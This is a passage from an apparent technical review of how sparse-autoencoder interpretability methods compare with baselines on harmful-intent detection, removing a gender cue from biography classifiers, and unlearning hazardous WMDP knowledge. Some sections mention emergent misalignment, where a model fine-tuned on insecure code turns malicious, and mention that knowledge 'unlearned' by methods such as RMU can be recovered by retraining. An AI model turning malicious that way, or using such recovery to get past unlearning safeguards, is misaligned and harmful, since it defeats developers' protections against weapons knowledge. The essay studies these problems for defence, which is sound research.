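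AxBench therefore probably underrated SAEs, though it is unclear by how much. Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards concepts for which they had already found a good entry, while AxBench tested methods on every concept in its list. The new procedure also needs labelled data, and the main attraction of an SAE was that it didn't need labels.

### Was the task badly chosen?

Marks responded on X to the DeepMind results. He was glad that researchers were trying practical applications but disappointed by what he saw as "bad judgement" in choosing them. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs or even about neural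 networks. He thought the arguments for that claim were fairly weak to begin with. He took the negative result as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. But he still considered the task relevant, arguing that if SAEs are supposed to be useful, they should be useful for things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concept, or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model. He also agreed that the choice of tasks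 could be much better and asked for suggestions.

Marks seems right about the sparse probes. In its post, the DeepMind team admits that it no longer knows whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But his objection does not apply to the reconstruction result, because the probes there could use everything the SAE had kept. They still did worse, which is evidence about SAEs in particular.

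Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that the labels record what people mean by harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that captured the model's concept would score lower, even though interpretability researchers should arguably want to find that concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

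It is also unclear whether these experiments tested interpretability at all. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks (2025) defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. He therefore counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as a baseline from outside the field. By the same definition, an SAE probe does not qualify as interpretability if a formula picks the entries and nobody reads their descriptions. Marks told Nanda that he would accept a version in which people use the descriptions to decide which entries the probe may use.

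Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of the tasks with changed texts, using a language model in place of the people. The model ranked eight entries by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top entry raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, recovering little of what the probes had lost.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, offer a way to reconcile these failures with the successes reported elsewhere. In detection and steering, researchers name the concept in advance. SAEs do badly at these tasks because there are many other ways to act on a named concept, and because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. SAEs are more useful when researchers are searching for unknown concepts, because few other methods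 can produce a long list of precise candidates.

One of their examples uses news headlines and data on how many readers engaged with them. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods for finding topics in text. In the other example, a model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line, and further experiments confirmed that it was planning the rhyme.

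Unreliable entries do less harm in discovery than in detection. A detector that misses a third of harmful requests is a bad one, but researchers can still take an idea from an entry that misses a third of the relevant headlines and check it directly against the data.

The distinction is useful but less clear-cut than Peng and colleagues suggest. They drew it after the results were known, and two of them had also led the headline study. SAEs have succeeded with at least one known concept. In an experiment with little labelled data, they were better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, though Google DeepMind's team considers that case niche.

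Discovery also has baselines, and some are strong. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE entry that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. Through another entry, they noticed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found that ordinary logistic regression exposed both problems. To find the second, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The first SAE entry was still considerably better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled sentences correctly.

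### Rules for a fair baseline

A fair comparison gives every method the same data, access to the model and computing power. If someone builds a steering vector from a set of examples about honesty, Marks would compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting the same examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. SAEs are harder to compare fairly because they need no labels but take a lot of compute to train. A researcher who doesn't count the compute used to train an existing SAE should let the baselines use existing models on the same terms.

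Processing the inputs to both methods in the same way may not make a comparison fair, because each method needs processing that suits it. In the Anthropic study, the baseline, like the SAE classifier, used the highest value of each number across the prompt. For an SAE entry, that value shows whether a concept came up anywhere in the prompt. The individual numbers in an activation have no such meaning, so the same operation worked poorly for them.

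Researchers should also tune the interpretability method and the baselines equally. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of their five baseline methods. They acknowledge that SAE probes might have won with more work, but think researchers should then put as much effort into the baselines. Equal tuning also keeps researchers from underrating interpretability methods. The DeepMind team followed this rule when it gave its SAEs extra training on chat data before accepting a disappointing result.

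A method should be compared with the best alternative that exists, even one the researcher has not thought of, so in practice the researcher needs to ask sceptics for suggestions. The best alternative may be very simple. Marks learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies was competitive with his own method for removing gender bias. He also thinks that asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline in every study he knows of on classifying statements as true or false.

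Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, since developers train models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the claim is only that an SAE entry has the effect its description implies, which can be true even if prompting works better. But if the claim is that SAEs are a good way to control a model, prompting is a fair baseline, because anyone who wants control can write a prompt.

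An evaluation also needs a control, which is a copy of the method with only the interpretability step removed. Beating a rival method shows that the whole procedure works, but the gain may come from careful data cleaning or a good final classifier. The DeepMind team's comparison of probes on original and reconstructed activations is such a control, because only the SAE differs. If people choose entries by reading descriptions, researchers could shuffle the descriptions and have people choose again. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs, which serve as a control for the learned dictionary.

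### Three kinds of demonstration

When a method beats a baseline, the strength of that evidence depends on what the baseline was allowed to use. Marks calls a comparison a *fair fight* when all methods work under the same restrictions, even artificial ones. In his biography experiment, for example, no method could use biographies of male nurses or female professors. Winning a fair fight is evidence that an insight is real, but it does not show that anyone should use the method, since the restriction may not exist outside the experiment.

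In a *no holds barred* demonstration, rivals may do anything that solves the problem, including collecting the missing data. Marks says his method would certainly lose on the biographies, because someone could generate synthetic ones that separate gender from profession. A method that wins under these conditions is the best available solution to the problem as stated, but the problem may not be one that anyone has. A demonstration *in the wild* uses a problem that arose in practice, and only this kind directly supports a claim of practical usefulness.

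When researchers already have good labels for a concept, there is little difference between a comparison that restricts what each method can use and one that allows anything, because the restrictions withhold little of value. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than the baselines with the existing labels, so there was no need to let the baselines use more.

### Verdict by the five criteria

The task largely meets the criterion of having a known ground truth, although the labels describe the texts rather than the model's own concepts. Some labels are also wrong, and what counts as harmful depends partly on who is labelling.

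A proxy task should be hard to solve with plain supervised learning, and classifying known concepts fails this criterion almost by definition. The DeepMind team tried to make the task harder by testing on unfamiliar data, but a linear probe still performed well. Few or noisy labels also make the task harder, but they affect SAE probes as well.

Safety relevance varies with the concept. Detecting harmful intent is clearly useful for monitoring, while detecting mentions of living rooms is not. The most practical finding of the DeepMind study may be that a linear probe, which needs little compute, detects harmful intent so well. The harmful intent task is also reasonably realistic, since it uses real jailbreaks and a model that people actually used. AxBench is less realistic because language models wrote the examples and graded the answers.

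A high score on this task is poor evidence of understanding, because a linear probe can score 0.999 without anyone learning what information it uses. A low score is more informative when someone has claimed that a method captures all the important information in an activation, as some researchers had hoped SAEs would. To test whether people can use an insight, the task needs to withhold the labels that make an ordinary classifier effective.

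## Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on, like the hospital in the pneumonia X-ray example. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a task around such a cue in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender.

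### The biography task

The classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The test data contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender does not predict profession in the test data. Nobody may use labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors to build the classifier, which rules out the obvious supervised solution.

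Suppose each group has 100 people, and a classifier uses only gender. It labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse.

| Group | In the training data? | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | Yes | Professor | 100 of 100 |
| Female nurses | Yes | Nurse | 100 of 100 |
| Male nurses | No | Professor | 0 of 100 |
| Female professors | No | Nurse | 0 of 100 |

This classifier is right about all 200 people of the kinds it saw in training, but only 200 of the 400 people in the balanced test (50%). A classifier that used only profession would also score 100% in training, so a researcher cannot tell from the training score which of the two they have.

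The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained fell between these extremes. It was a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. On the balanced test it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Let $a$ be its accuracy on the two groups it had seen and $b$ its accuracy on the other two. A wrong answer about a male nurse or a female professor is always the answer that matches their gender, so

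$$\frac{a+b}{2}=0.619,\qquad \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=0.874$$

This gives $a\approx0.99$ and $b\approx0.25$, so the classifier was almost perfect on the familiar groups but misclassified about three quarters of the people in the unfamiliar ones.

### How SHIFT works

The method that Marks and colleagues proposed is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts by finding out which SAE entries the classifier depends on. The team had trained SAEs at many points in Pythia, from the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before any layer has processed it) to the last layer. The effect of an entry on one biography $x$ is

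$$m(x\mid \text{entry set to }0)-m(x)$$

where $m$ is the classifier's error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the error rises a lot when the entry is off, the classifier was relying on it. Rerunning the model for every entry would take too long, so the team estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the error changes as an entry's activity changes. They found 67 entries with effects above their threshold.

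A person then judged whether each of the 67 entries was related to profession. For each entry, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when it was removed. They rejected one entry because it was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". The person rejected 55 entries in total. They could do this because they knew that the labels were supposed to mean profession, which the training data doesn't show.

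Finally, the team set the 55 entries to zero and retrained the last linear layer on the same biased biographies. Gender still predicted every label, so the classifier could easily have learned to use it again if the SAEs had left enough traces of it in the activations. It mostly did not, and Marks thinks the experiment did establish this.

### SHIFT against a concept bottleneck

Most methods for removing spurious cues need at least some examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The only reasonable competing method Marks could think of that doesn't need such examples was a *concept bottleneck*. The team chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar the model's representation of a biography was to its representation of each word. The classifier's only inputs were these 20 similarity scores. Like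 SHIFT, the method relies on human knowledge of the task, but uses it to choose what to keep rather than what to remove.

The published version of the study repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia accuracy | Pythia worst group | Gemma accuracy | Gemma worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
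| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on the data that the task withholds. Retraining mattered most on Gemma, where people had rejected 43 of 46 entries and the classifier had lost useful information along with the gender cue. The concept bottleneck was behind by ten points on Pythia and five on Gemma.

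Two controls suggest that the choice of entries mattered. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen SAE entries changed almost nothing. The team also tried SHIFT on individual neurons, but gave up because people could not tell what the neurons represented. Even when the team used gender labels to choose which neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5% on Pythia and fell slightly on Gemma.

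### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method worked just as well as SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training an ordinary linear classifier on the biased data. The classifier scored 93.7%, with 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT on Pythia.

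This rival method used activations from an earlier layer than SHIFT did. On SHIFT's layer its accuracy was only 86.5%, so SHIFT does better if both methods must use the same layer. But the task doesn't require that, and anyone who wanted a working classifier could choose the better layer.

The same post also explains why such a crude method can compete. Of the 55 entries that SHIFT switched off, 10 belonged to the SAE on the embeddings. An embedding represents a token without its context, so switching off one of these entries is close to deleting a set of words. Switching off those 10 alone gave 85.6% accuracy before any retraining, close to the 88.5% for all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84%, but just 58.5% on the worst group. The task hardly needs a language model, since a classifier given only the averaged embeddings from a different model reached 92.7% once the gendered words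 were removed.

Marks agreed with the main criticism. He now worries that SHIFT may work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. He considers the results without embedding entries very weak evidence against this, and even that is doubtful, since many of the entries SHIFT found in later layers also just detect gendered pronouns or names.

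SHIFT does have the advantage that it can expose a cue nobody has noticed, whereas someone who deletes words has to know which ones to delete. The advantage is small in this case, because a list of the words that most affected the original classifier would probably have had "she" near the top. Marks himself is unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering spurious cues.

A task that distinguishes the two methods needs a cue that no list of words can capture. Marks suggests using product reviews, with the type of product as the intended label and the reviewer's opinion as the cue. In the training data, every book review would be favourable and every kitchen appliance review unfavourable. Deleting "terrible" and "excellent" would not remove the cue, because "I wanted to love this blender" is a complaint with no negative words. If SHIFT still produced a good classifier, it would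 be doing more than deleting words.

However, a language model could now rewrite every review in a neutral tone, which is more powerful than deleting words and also needs no access to activations. SHIFT should have to beat this method as well. The post proposes harder tests, including building better deception detectors and changing *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. A reward model may give high scores to flattering answers as well as correct ones, and researchers could try to stop it rewarding flattery without making it worse at rewarding correctness. Deleting a list of words seems unlikely to achieve this.

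### Automating the task

Having a person read dozens of entries is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore gave the job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each entry, the model saw five passages that activated it and five tokens it promoted, and rated how closely the entry was related to each concept from 0 to 4. The team scored an SAE by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered:

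$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{after}}$ is its accuracy after the chosen entries are turned off, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise the intended concept directly. The original Pythia result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

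Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where Claude's ratings differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude often gave a 0 to entries that were related to a concept, so the team counted any rating above 0 as a connection.

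They also tried a version without a judge, which trains a second probe to predict gender and switches off the entries that most affect it. SAE scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the version without a judge took seconds. *SAEBench* includes a test like this, called *spurious correlation removal*. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it in November 2026, choosing entries with a probe trained on the spurious label and leaving the biased classifier unchanged afterwards.

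Choosing entries this way removes the main difficulty of the original task. This selection requires labels that isolate gender, and a researcher who has those can remove bias with standard methods, without an SAE. Marks and colleagues made the same kind of selection, but only to estimate how well a person could possibly choose. Choosing this way also doesn't require anyone to understand the entries, so a high score shows only that a few of them contain most of the information about gender. The original result also showed that a person could recognise those entries.

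*SAEBench* measures how completely and cleanly an SAE isolates a concept, so it may not need to test whether another method would remove the cue better. For most SAE designs, larger dictionaries did worse on the test, a pattern that reconstruction scores don't show. This may be because larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrow entries.

The test is also unreliable as a measure of SAE quality. David Chanin, who helped to build SAEBench, audited the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* using artificial activations whose true features he knew. With 10 entries switched off, a perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one entry for the cue, so switching off nine more can only do harm. Overall, scores still tended to rise with quality (a correlation of 0.65), but with 500 entries off they tended to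 fall (−0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, two of four SAEs scored worse as training went on, even with only 10 entries off. Chanin recommends against using the test.

### Keeping the knowledge but not the bias

The biography task rewards a method for erasing every trace of gender. A commenter on the post about word deletion objected that this makes models worse at reasoning about real-world correlations. That hardly matters for a classifier that only sorts biographies, but it could matter for a general-purpose model.

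Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, set the stricter goal of making Gemma-2-9B rely less on stereotypes while still recognising demographic information, such as what a name suggests about a person. Switching off SAE entries chosen by their effect on the model's output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. For bias about education, choosing entries by correlation was more effective. This kind of task is harder to pass with a crude method such as deleting all gendered words, which would also remove information the model is supposed to recognise.

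### Controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the idea behind SHIFT from classifiers to the training of language models. Researchers first look for directions in the activations that may represent an unwanted concept, for example with an SAE, and examine the texts that activate them. They then remove the unwanted directions while they fine-tune the model. If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, an activation $x$ becomes

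$$x'=x-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The model cannot reduce its training error by relying more on these directions, because they have no effect on its output during training. It has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the researchers run the model without removing the directions.

The first tests of the technique used multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue that always agreed with the correct answer in training, as gender did in the biographies. The technique steered models towards the intended rule without any examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagreed. Marks, who worked on the project, considers this setting only slightly richer than classification, and the post about word deletion describes the results as promising but the settings as still fairly toy.

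A more demanding test used *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers wanted the model to learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. With concept ablation, it still learned the task but was up to ten times less misaligned than models fine-tuned normally on the same data.

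Deleting words doesn't help here, because the training examples are code that the model is supposed to learn. Other methods are more serious rivals. Developers could mix ordinary conversations with well-behaved answers into the training data. They could also use *inoculation prompting*, another technique from 2025, in which each training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour and developers leave that request out after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. Inoculation prompting has also reduced emergent misalignment, and it doesn't require anyone to look inside the model.

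Marks's version of the problem forbids changes to the training data, which excludes both rival methods. This rule is legitimate for a fair comparison, but it would be hard to defend in practice, where adding a sentence to each prompt takes almost no effort. The case for concept ablation is stronger when developers cannot describe the unwanted behaviour well enough to ask for it in a prompt, but can recognise it among the directions they find.

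### Verdict by the five criteria

The biography task has clear ground truth about the classifier's behaviour, because the evaluator has the profession labels for all four groups. It provides less certainty about the model's internals, because nobody knows the correct list of gender-related entries and people can disagree about whether an entry belongs on it.

The original task is also hard to solve with plain supervised learning, but only because its rules exclude biographies that anyone could easily collect. SAEBench's version removes this obstacle by using gender labels. Comparable data is hard to obtain in real cases such as the pneumonia X-rays, and for reward models, where people may be unable to tell which answers are good and which only look good.

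That second case is the task's main connection to safety, but the connection is loose. Pronouns are among the easiest cues to find and remove, while a preference for answers that look good could be spread through everything a reward model has learned. The biographies are real, but the perfect split by gender is artificial and Pythia-70M is tiny. Emergent misalignment is closer to a real safety problem and involves models that write open-ended text.

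The task is weakest on sensitivity to genuine understanding, since a short list of words scores as well as a careful study of 67 SAE entries. SHIFT's success is still some evidence that people identified entries related to gender, because random entries had no such effect. It is poor evidence that they could identify the entries for a cue that isn't visible in the words. Product reviews would be an easy way to test this, though a reward model that favours flattery would be a better one.

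## Removing knowledge from a model

*Unlearning* means making a trained model lose a body of knowledge while keeping everything else. Researchers first studied it for privacy, so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data, and later for safety. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted texts. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so researchers alter the trained model and then test it. Accuracy should fall on questions about the unwanted knowledge and stay the same on other questions.

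The biography task also involved removing one thing and keeping the rest. In that task, the evaluator could see from the classifier's answers whether it still relied on gender, but a model that stops answering questions correctly may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them.

### The WMDP questions and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. To avoid publishing truly dangerous material, they asked about topics that lead up to it or are close to it. Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

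An unlearning method may use a *forget set* of relevant papers and a *retain set* of ordinary text, but not the questions themselves. Researchers usually use MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, to check that the model keeps its other knowledge.

Li and colleagues also proposed a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes three of the model's layers to minimise

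$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h'-c\,u\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h'-h\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation in the original model and $h'$ is the same activation in the altered one. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ makes it large, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term gives dangerous text a large, meaningless activation that later layers cannot use, the right-hand term keeps activations on ordinary text as they were, and neither requires anyone to interpret the model.

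On Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The best of three older methods lowered accuracy to 43.8% on the biology questions and by about seven points on MMLU. But RMU also removed harmless knowledge close to the target, and accuracy on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

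### Suppressing SAE entries

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to unlearn the biology questions with SAEs. They hoped an interpretable method would give people more confidence that the knowledge was gone. They measured how often each SAE entry was active on the forget set and the retain set, and discarded entries active too often on the retain set (for example, on more than 1% of tokens). They then selected the 10 to 50 remaining entries that were active most often on the forget set. Whenever one of these became active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

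One small Gemma model, for example, had an entry that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. When the model was asked a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting this entry to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 made the model give one particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. A model that had never learned the fact should have been unsure rather than confident in a wrong answer.

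*SAEBench* points out that pushing a few entries hard can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. A method that does this looks more like steering than removal. Setting entries to zero is a stricter test, because it removes a concept's influence only if researchers have found all the entries that represent it.

Suppressing several SAE entries at once made Gemma-2-2B lose about as much of the unwanted knowledge as RMU did. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects, but apparently less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues also ran a control in which the chosen entries still triggered the intervention, but the intervention pushed randomly selected entries instead. The control worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B, so the chosen directions mattered in that model. It worked just as well as the original intervention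 on the older Gemma model, which suggests that the SAE was useful there only for detecting biology and that any large disturbance after detection would have had the same effect.

SAEBench turned this procedure into a score for SAEs. It counts only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so the original model's accuracy is 100%. The test covers 16 combinations of settings, discards those that lower accuracy on the retained subjects to 99% or less, and uses the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the rest.

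Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning question sets, so the score depends on a single topic. SAEs from late layers scored near zero regardless of size. A more serious problem is that the test checks for retained knowledge only in US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so an SAE that removed nearly all of the model's biology knowledge could still score very well. The test would miss the kind of damage RMU did to virology. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves this test out of its audit because the test requires chat models.

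### Acting only on relevant text

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got much better results by suppressing entries only when the text as a whole seemed to be about the unwanted topic. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), first calculates the share of a text's $T$ tokens on which at least one chosen entry is active:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\text{a chosen entry is active at token }t]$$

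DSG uses a threshold that about 95% of the texts in the retain set fall below. If a new text exceeds it, DSG sets all the chosen entries to a large negative value at every token; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. With the earlier method, a mention of adaptation in a history question could be enough to trigger the suppression.

They tested DSG on the 522 biology questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. For each method, they reported the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on the retained subjects.

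| Method | Biology questions (lower is better) | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Static SAE suppression (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The retained subjects were the same four as in SAEBench, so these figures don't show whether the model kept the rest of its biology knowledge. A second experiment tests precision better. Muhamed and colleagues trained a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget them while keeping what it knew from a fan wiki about the same stories. DSG reduced the model's score on questions about the books by 94.7%, compared with 3.9% for RMU, and did not lower its score on the wiki.

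Much of the improvement comes from choosing which texts to apply suppression to. Applying strong suppression to every text still removed the biology knowledge but also lowered accuracy on the other subjects. Choosing the texts is a classification task, and ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes at detecting harmful intent. The table compares the SAE method only with other unlearning methods. A more informative baseline would be a linear probe, trained on the same forget and retain sets, that triggers the same suppression or simply blocks the answer. If that worked equally well, the SAE would be contributing little.

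RMU is also no longer the strongest baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use SAEs and lowered accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions more than RMU did on both models tested, while keeping slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

### Gone, hidden or refused

A model may score low because the knowledge is gone, because the knowledge is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it, or because the model refuses to answer. The usual scoring partly deals with refusal, since it takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most likely, even if the model would otherwise refuse. It cannot distinguish unused knowledge from knowledge that is gone. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

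Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed it, the weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from what they would have been if the true answer had been the other year. Formally,

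$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights after ordinary training, $U$ is the unlearning process, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model or only hidden them, so Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. If accuracy on the second group recovered, those facts must have been hidden. For RMU and two other unlearning methods, accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

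The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added to a model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy returned. Experiments that add facts to a model and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Most later studies also suggest that knowledge can remain in a model after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the display of knowledge without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that even harmless later training can restore forgotten content, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models with low accuracy on direct questions often still had recoverable knowledge.

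If retraining a model brings facts back, they were hidden rather than removed. If it doesn't, the facts may still be in the model, so this is weaker evidence that they were removed. Deeb and Roger expect that their retraining test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network.

The SAE methods described here don't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model. That may be acceptable if people can use the model only through its developer's servers. Muhamed and colleagues tested this situation and found that DSG resisted retraining better than RMU, but its protection also faded. *K-Bench* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that act only while a model is running. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach, without removing it completely, could be sufficient for safety, but they note that developers tend to overestimate how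 well a model resists attempts to reach it.

### Does the task need interpretability?

The standard unlearning task does not put ordinary training at a disadvantage, because the forget set provides the examples it needs of what the model should lose. Google DeepMind's team lists unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs gave poor results. DSG is a partial exception, but in its standard form it uses the same examples as competing methods.

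Interpretability could matter more when no forget set is available. For this case, Muhamed and colleagues searched written descriptions of SAE entries for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" and used the 20 most relevant entries. This version also beat RMU and the earlier SAE method. However, they tried several thresholds, and finding the best ones (60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity) required test questions. Entries chosen for biology in general may also suppress knowledge of biology in general, and testing the model on the retained subjects would hardly reveal this. The baselines should also include a language model told to flag questions about biology, since it would need no forget set either.

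A more promising use of interpretability is checking whether some other method has removed the knowledge. Developers have plenty of data for this, but they cannot tell from the model's ordinary answers whether the knowledge is gone or hidden. Li and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the activations of RMU models did only slightly better than chance, and took this as a sign that the knowledge was not merely hidden. But as Deeb and Roger point out, people have still extracted such knowledge from RMU models, so the probes must have missed it. In the small test model of *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe could still read a secret perfectly after an edit had stopped the model from revealing it, and the model revealed it again almost immediately when retrained. Probes can therefore show that knowledge remains, but failing to find it is weak evidence that it is gone.

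*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to this problem in models that generate text by refining many tokens at once. At each of three layers, it selects 64 entries that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and compares them with 64 random entries and 64 random directions. These controls are useful for checking whether selecting entries this way helps and whether an SAE is needed at all.

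A good test of such a checker also needs models for which the answer is already known. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes close to providing these, because it trained some models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology and others on unfiltered data. Evaluators could mix the filtered models with unfiltered ones treated with RMU, and ask people to sort them into the two groups. Retraining would be the baseline, so an interpretability method would have to use fewer resources or find knowledge that retraining misses, such as facts hidden in separate parts of the network.

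### Verdict by the five criteria

Evaluators know the correct answers to the questions but not whether a model has lost the knowledge, which is what they want to measure, so the standard task has only partial ground truth. It also does almost nothing to stop plain supervised learning from succeeding. Withholding the forget set helps somewhat, and checking another method's work helps more.

The task is clearly relevant to safety because developers want models that cannot help people make weapons, although the questions only approximate the dangerous knowledge. The task is realistic because it involves knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training, but the multiple-choice format makes it less so. The SAE results are also less realistic because they come from a 2-billion-parameter model that reliably knew the answers to only 522 of the 1,273 biology questions.

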